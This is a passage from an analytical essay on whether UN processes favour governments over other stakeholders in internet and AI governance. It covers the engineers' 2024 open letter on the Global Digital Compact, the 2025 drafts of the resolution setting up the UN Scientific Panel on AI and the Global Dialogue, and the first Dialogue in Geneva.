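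Many people in the field think the two models complement each other. Speakers at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WGIG+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* regarded the Tunis compromise as a successful marriage of the two within the UN. IGP calls it a "shotgun marriage" that should move towards divorce. The optimists have a good case for the IGF, because ministers and engineers can meet in a forum that makes no decisions without either giving up much. But when a process does end in a decision, it matters whether a government has the final say.

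### The engineers' letter and its critics

Governments made the final decisions on the Compact. In July 2024, while governments were still negotiating it, 39 engineers and other internet figures protested in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). They included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. The signatories feared that some proposals could "mandate more centralized governance", and they complained that people outside government had only weak ways to take part.

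The Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of civil society organisations, called talk of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist". It pointed out that, under the draft, governments were to work with all stakeholders "within their respective roles and responsibilities". The Forum took this wording as proof of a multistakeholder approach, whereas IGP reads it as putting governments in charge.

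The Forum also argued that only states can guarantee people's right to get online, and that the market had left half the world without a connection. That figure was too high; a speaker from the Internet Society put it at a third in June 2025. IGP credits commercial, social and private efforts with at least ninety percent of the spread of digital technology, but gives no source for that number. These figures don't determine how much governments should do for people whom companies find unprofitable to connect.

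The Forum's best point was that the engineers were defending an ideal, and that internet governance in practice "has been neither fully inclusive nor adequately representative". Mueller's history of ICANN's abolished elections supports this, as does his remark about who can afford to participate. For a small country with no large technology companies, a government delegation may be the only representation available. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, went further, arguing in Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* that loose multistakeholder arrangements had let the biggest companies capture the rules.

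The engineers were right about the process. Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society also noted that governments had negotiated the Compact "with limited input from other stakeholders", though she was otherwise fairly friendly to the result (Gaballa (2024), *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*). The Forum itself would have liked much deeper consultation. The engineers' fear about the contents was less well founded. By 19 August, Cerf had co-signed a letter endorsing a later draft, this time as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel. By contrast, Mueller's group thought that hardly anyone expected the Compact to play a significant role, and that the real threat to the internet's own institutions came from national governments acting alone.

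### Drafting the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue

The negotiations over the two AI bodies are a better test of the claim that UN processes favour states, because successive drafts show what changed. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a three-week window for written submissions in February 2025 and two stakeholder sessions, on 18 February and 2 April. It also lists eight readings of the drafts between April and the end of May, and separate consultations with member states. All four revisions came out after the last stakeholder session.

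*Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, from the civil society alliance CADE, describes the 15 May revision. The later versions are the UN General Assembly's own texts.

| Version (2025) | Who would choose the Panel | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected from states' nominees and half picked by the Secretary-General | A declaration on AI governance |
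| 4 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list, with "due consideration" for nominations by states and others | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| 24 June | The Assembly, on the same terms | A resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | The Assembly, with no preference for any nominator | A declaration that stakeholders could endorse |
| 26 August (adopted) | The Assembly, with "due consideration" for states' nominations only | "Common understandings", taking account of stakeholders' contributions |

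Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights group, called the June version "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), because it dropped the independent committee and gave stakeholders a smaller role in the Dialogue. This is mostly fair, although states would have chosen half of that committee, and the June draft also dropped a proposed plenary under the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. The G77 and China objected too, but they wanted member states to come first and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI policies.

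The most telling changes came last. In July the UN General Assembly's draft gave states' nominees no advantage and would have let companies and charities endorse the declaration. By August the General Assembly had removed the right to endorse and restored the preference for states' nominees, without the mention of other nominations that had accompanied it in June. Neither change was enormous. The preference called for "due consideration" rather than a quota, anyone could still answer the open call, and endorsing a text negotiated by others is a modest privilege. But both changes favoured states, and stakeholders had no scheduled session at which to object.

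### Who spoke and who decided at the first Dialogue

At the opening in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres said that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In its published programme, the United Nations gave governments two hours of the first day's plenary, followed by one hour for stakeholders. At NETmundial in 2014, by contrast, speakers from each group took turns.

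The thematic discussions were more open. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs had invited both governments and stakeholders to apply to lead them. Afterwards, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs' commitment to bringing in diverse stakeholders and asked them to reflect the civil society groups' points in the official summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the summary's recurring themes included human rights, the protection of children and multistakeholder engagement. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the groups. The co-chairs wrote the summary, so stakeholders could suggest wording but not insist on it.

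The governments were also divided. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares their statements. The EU, Australia, and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the G77 and China, Japan, and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was wider access to AI technology. A civil society group that cares about human rights might therefore have more in common with Uruguay's delegation than with many of the companies present, which a simple contrast between states and stakeholders tends to hide.

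Participants made no binding decisions in Geneva, so an extra hour of speaking time mattered little. The May 2027 session will be a harder test because its co-chairs must seek agreement through "intergovernmental consultations". Companies, engineers and civil society may submit contributions, but the agreement will be among governments only.
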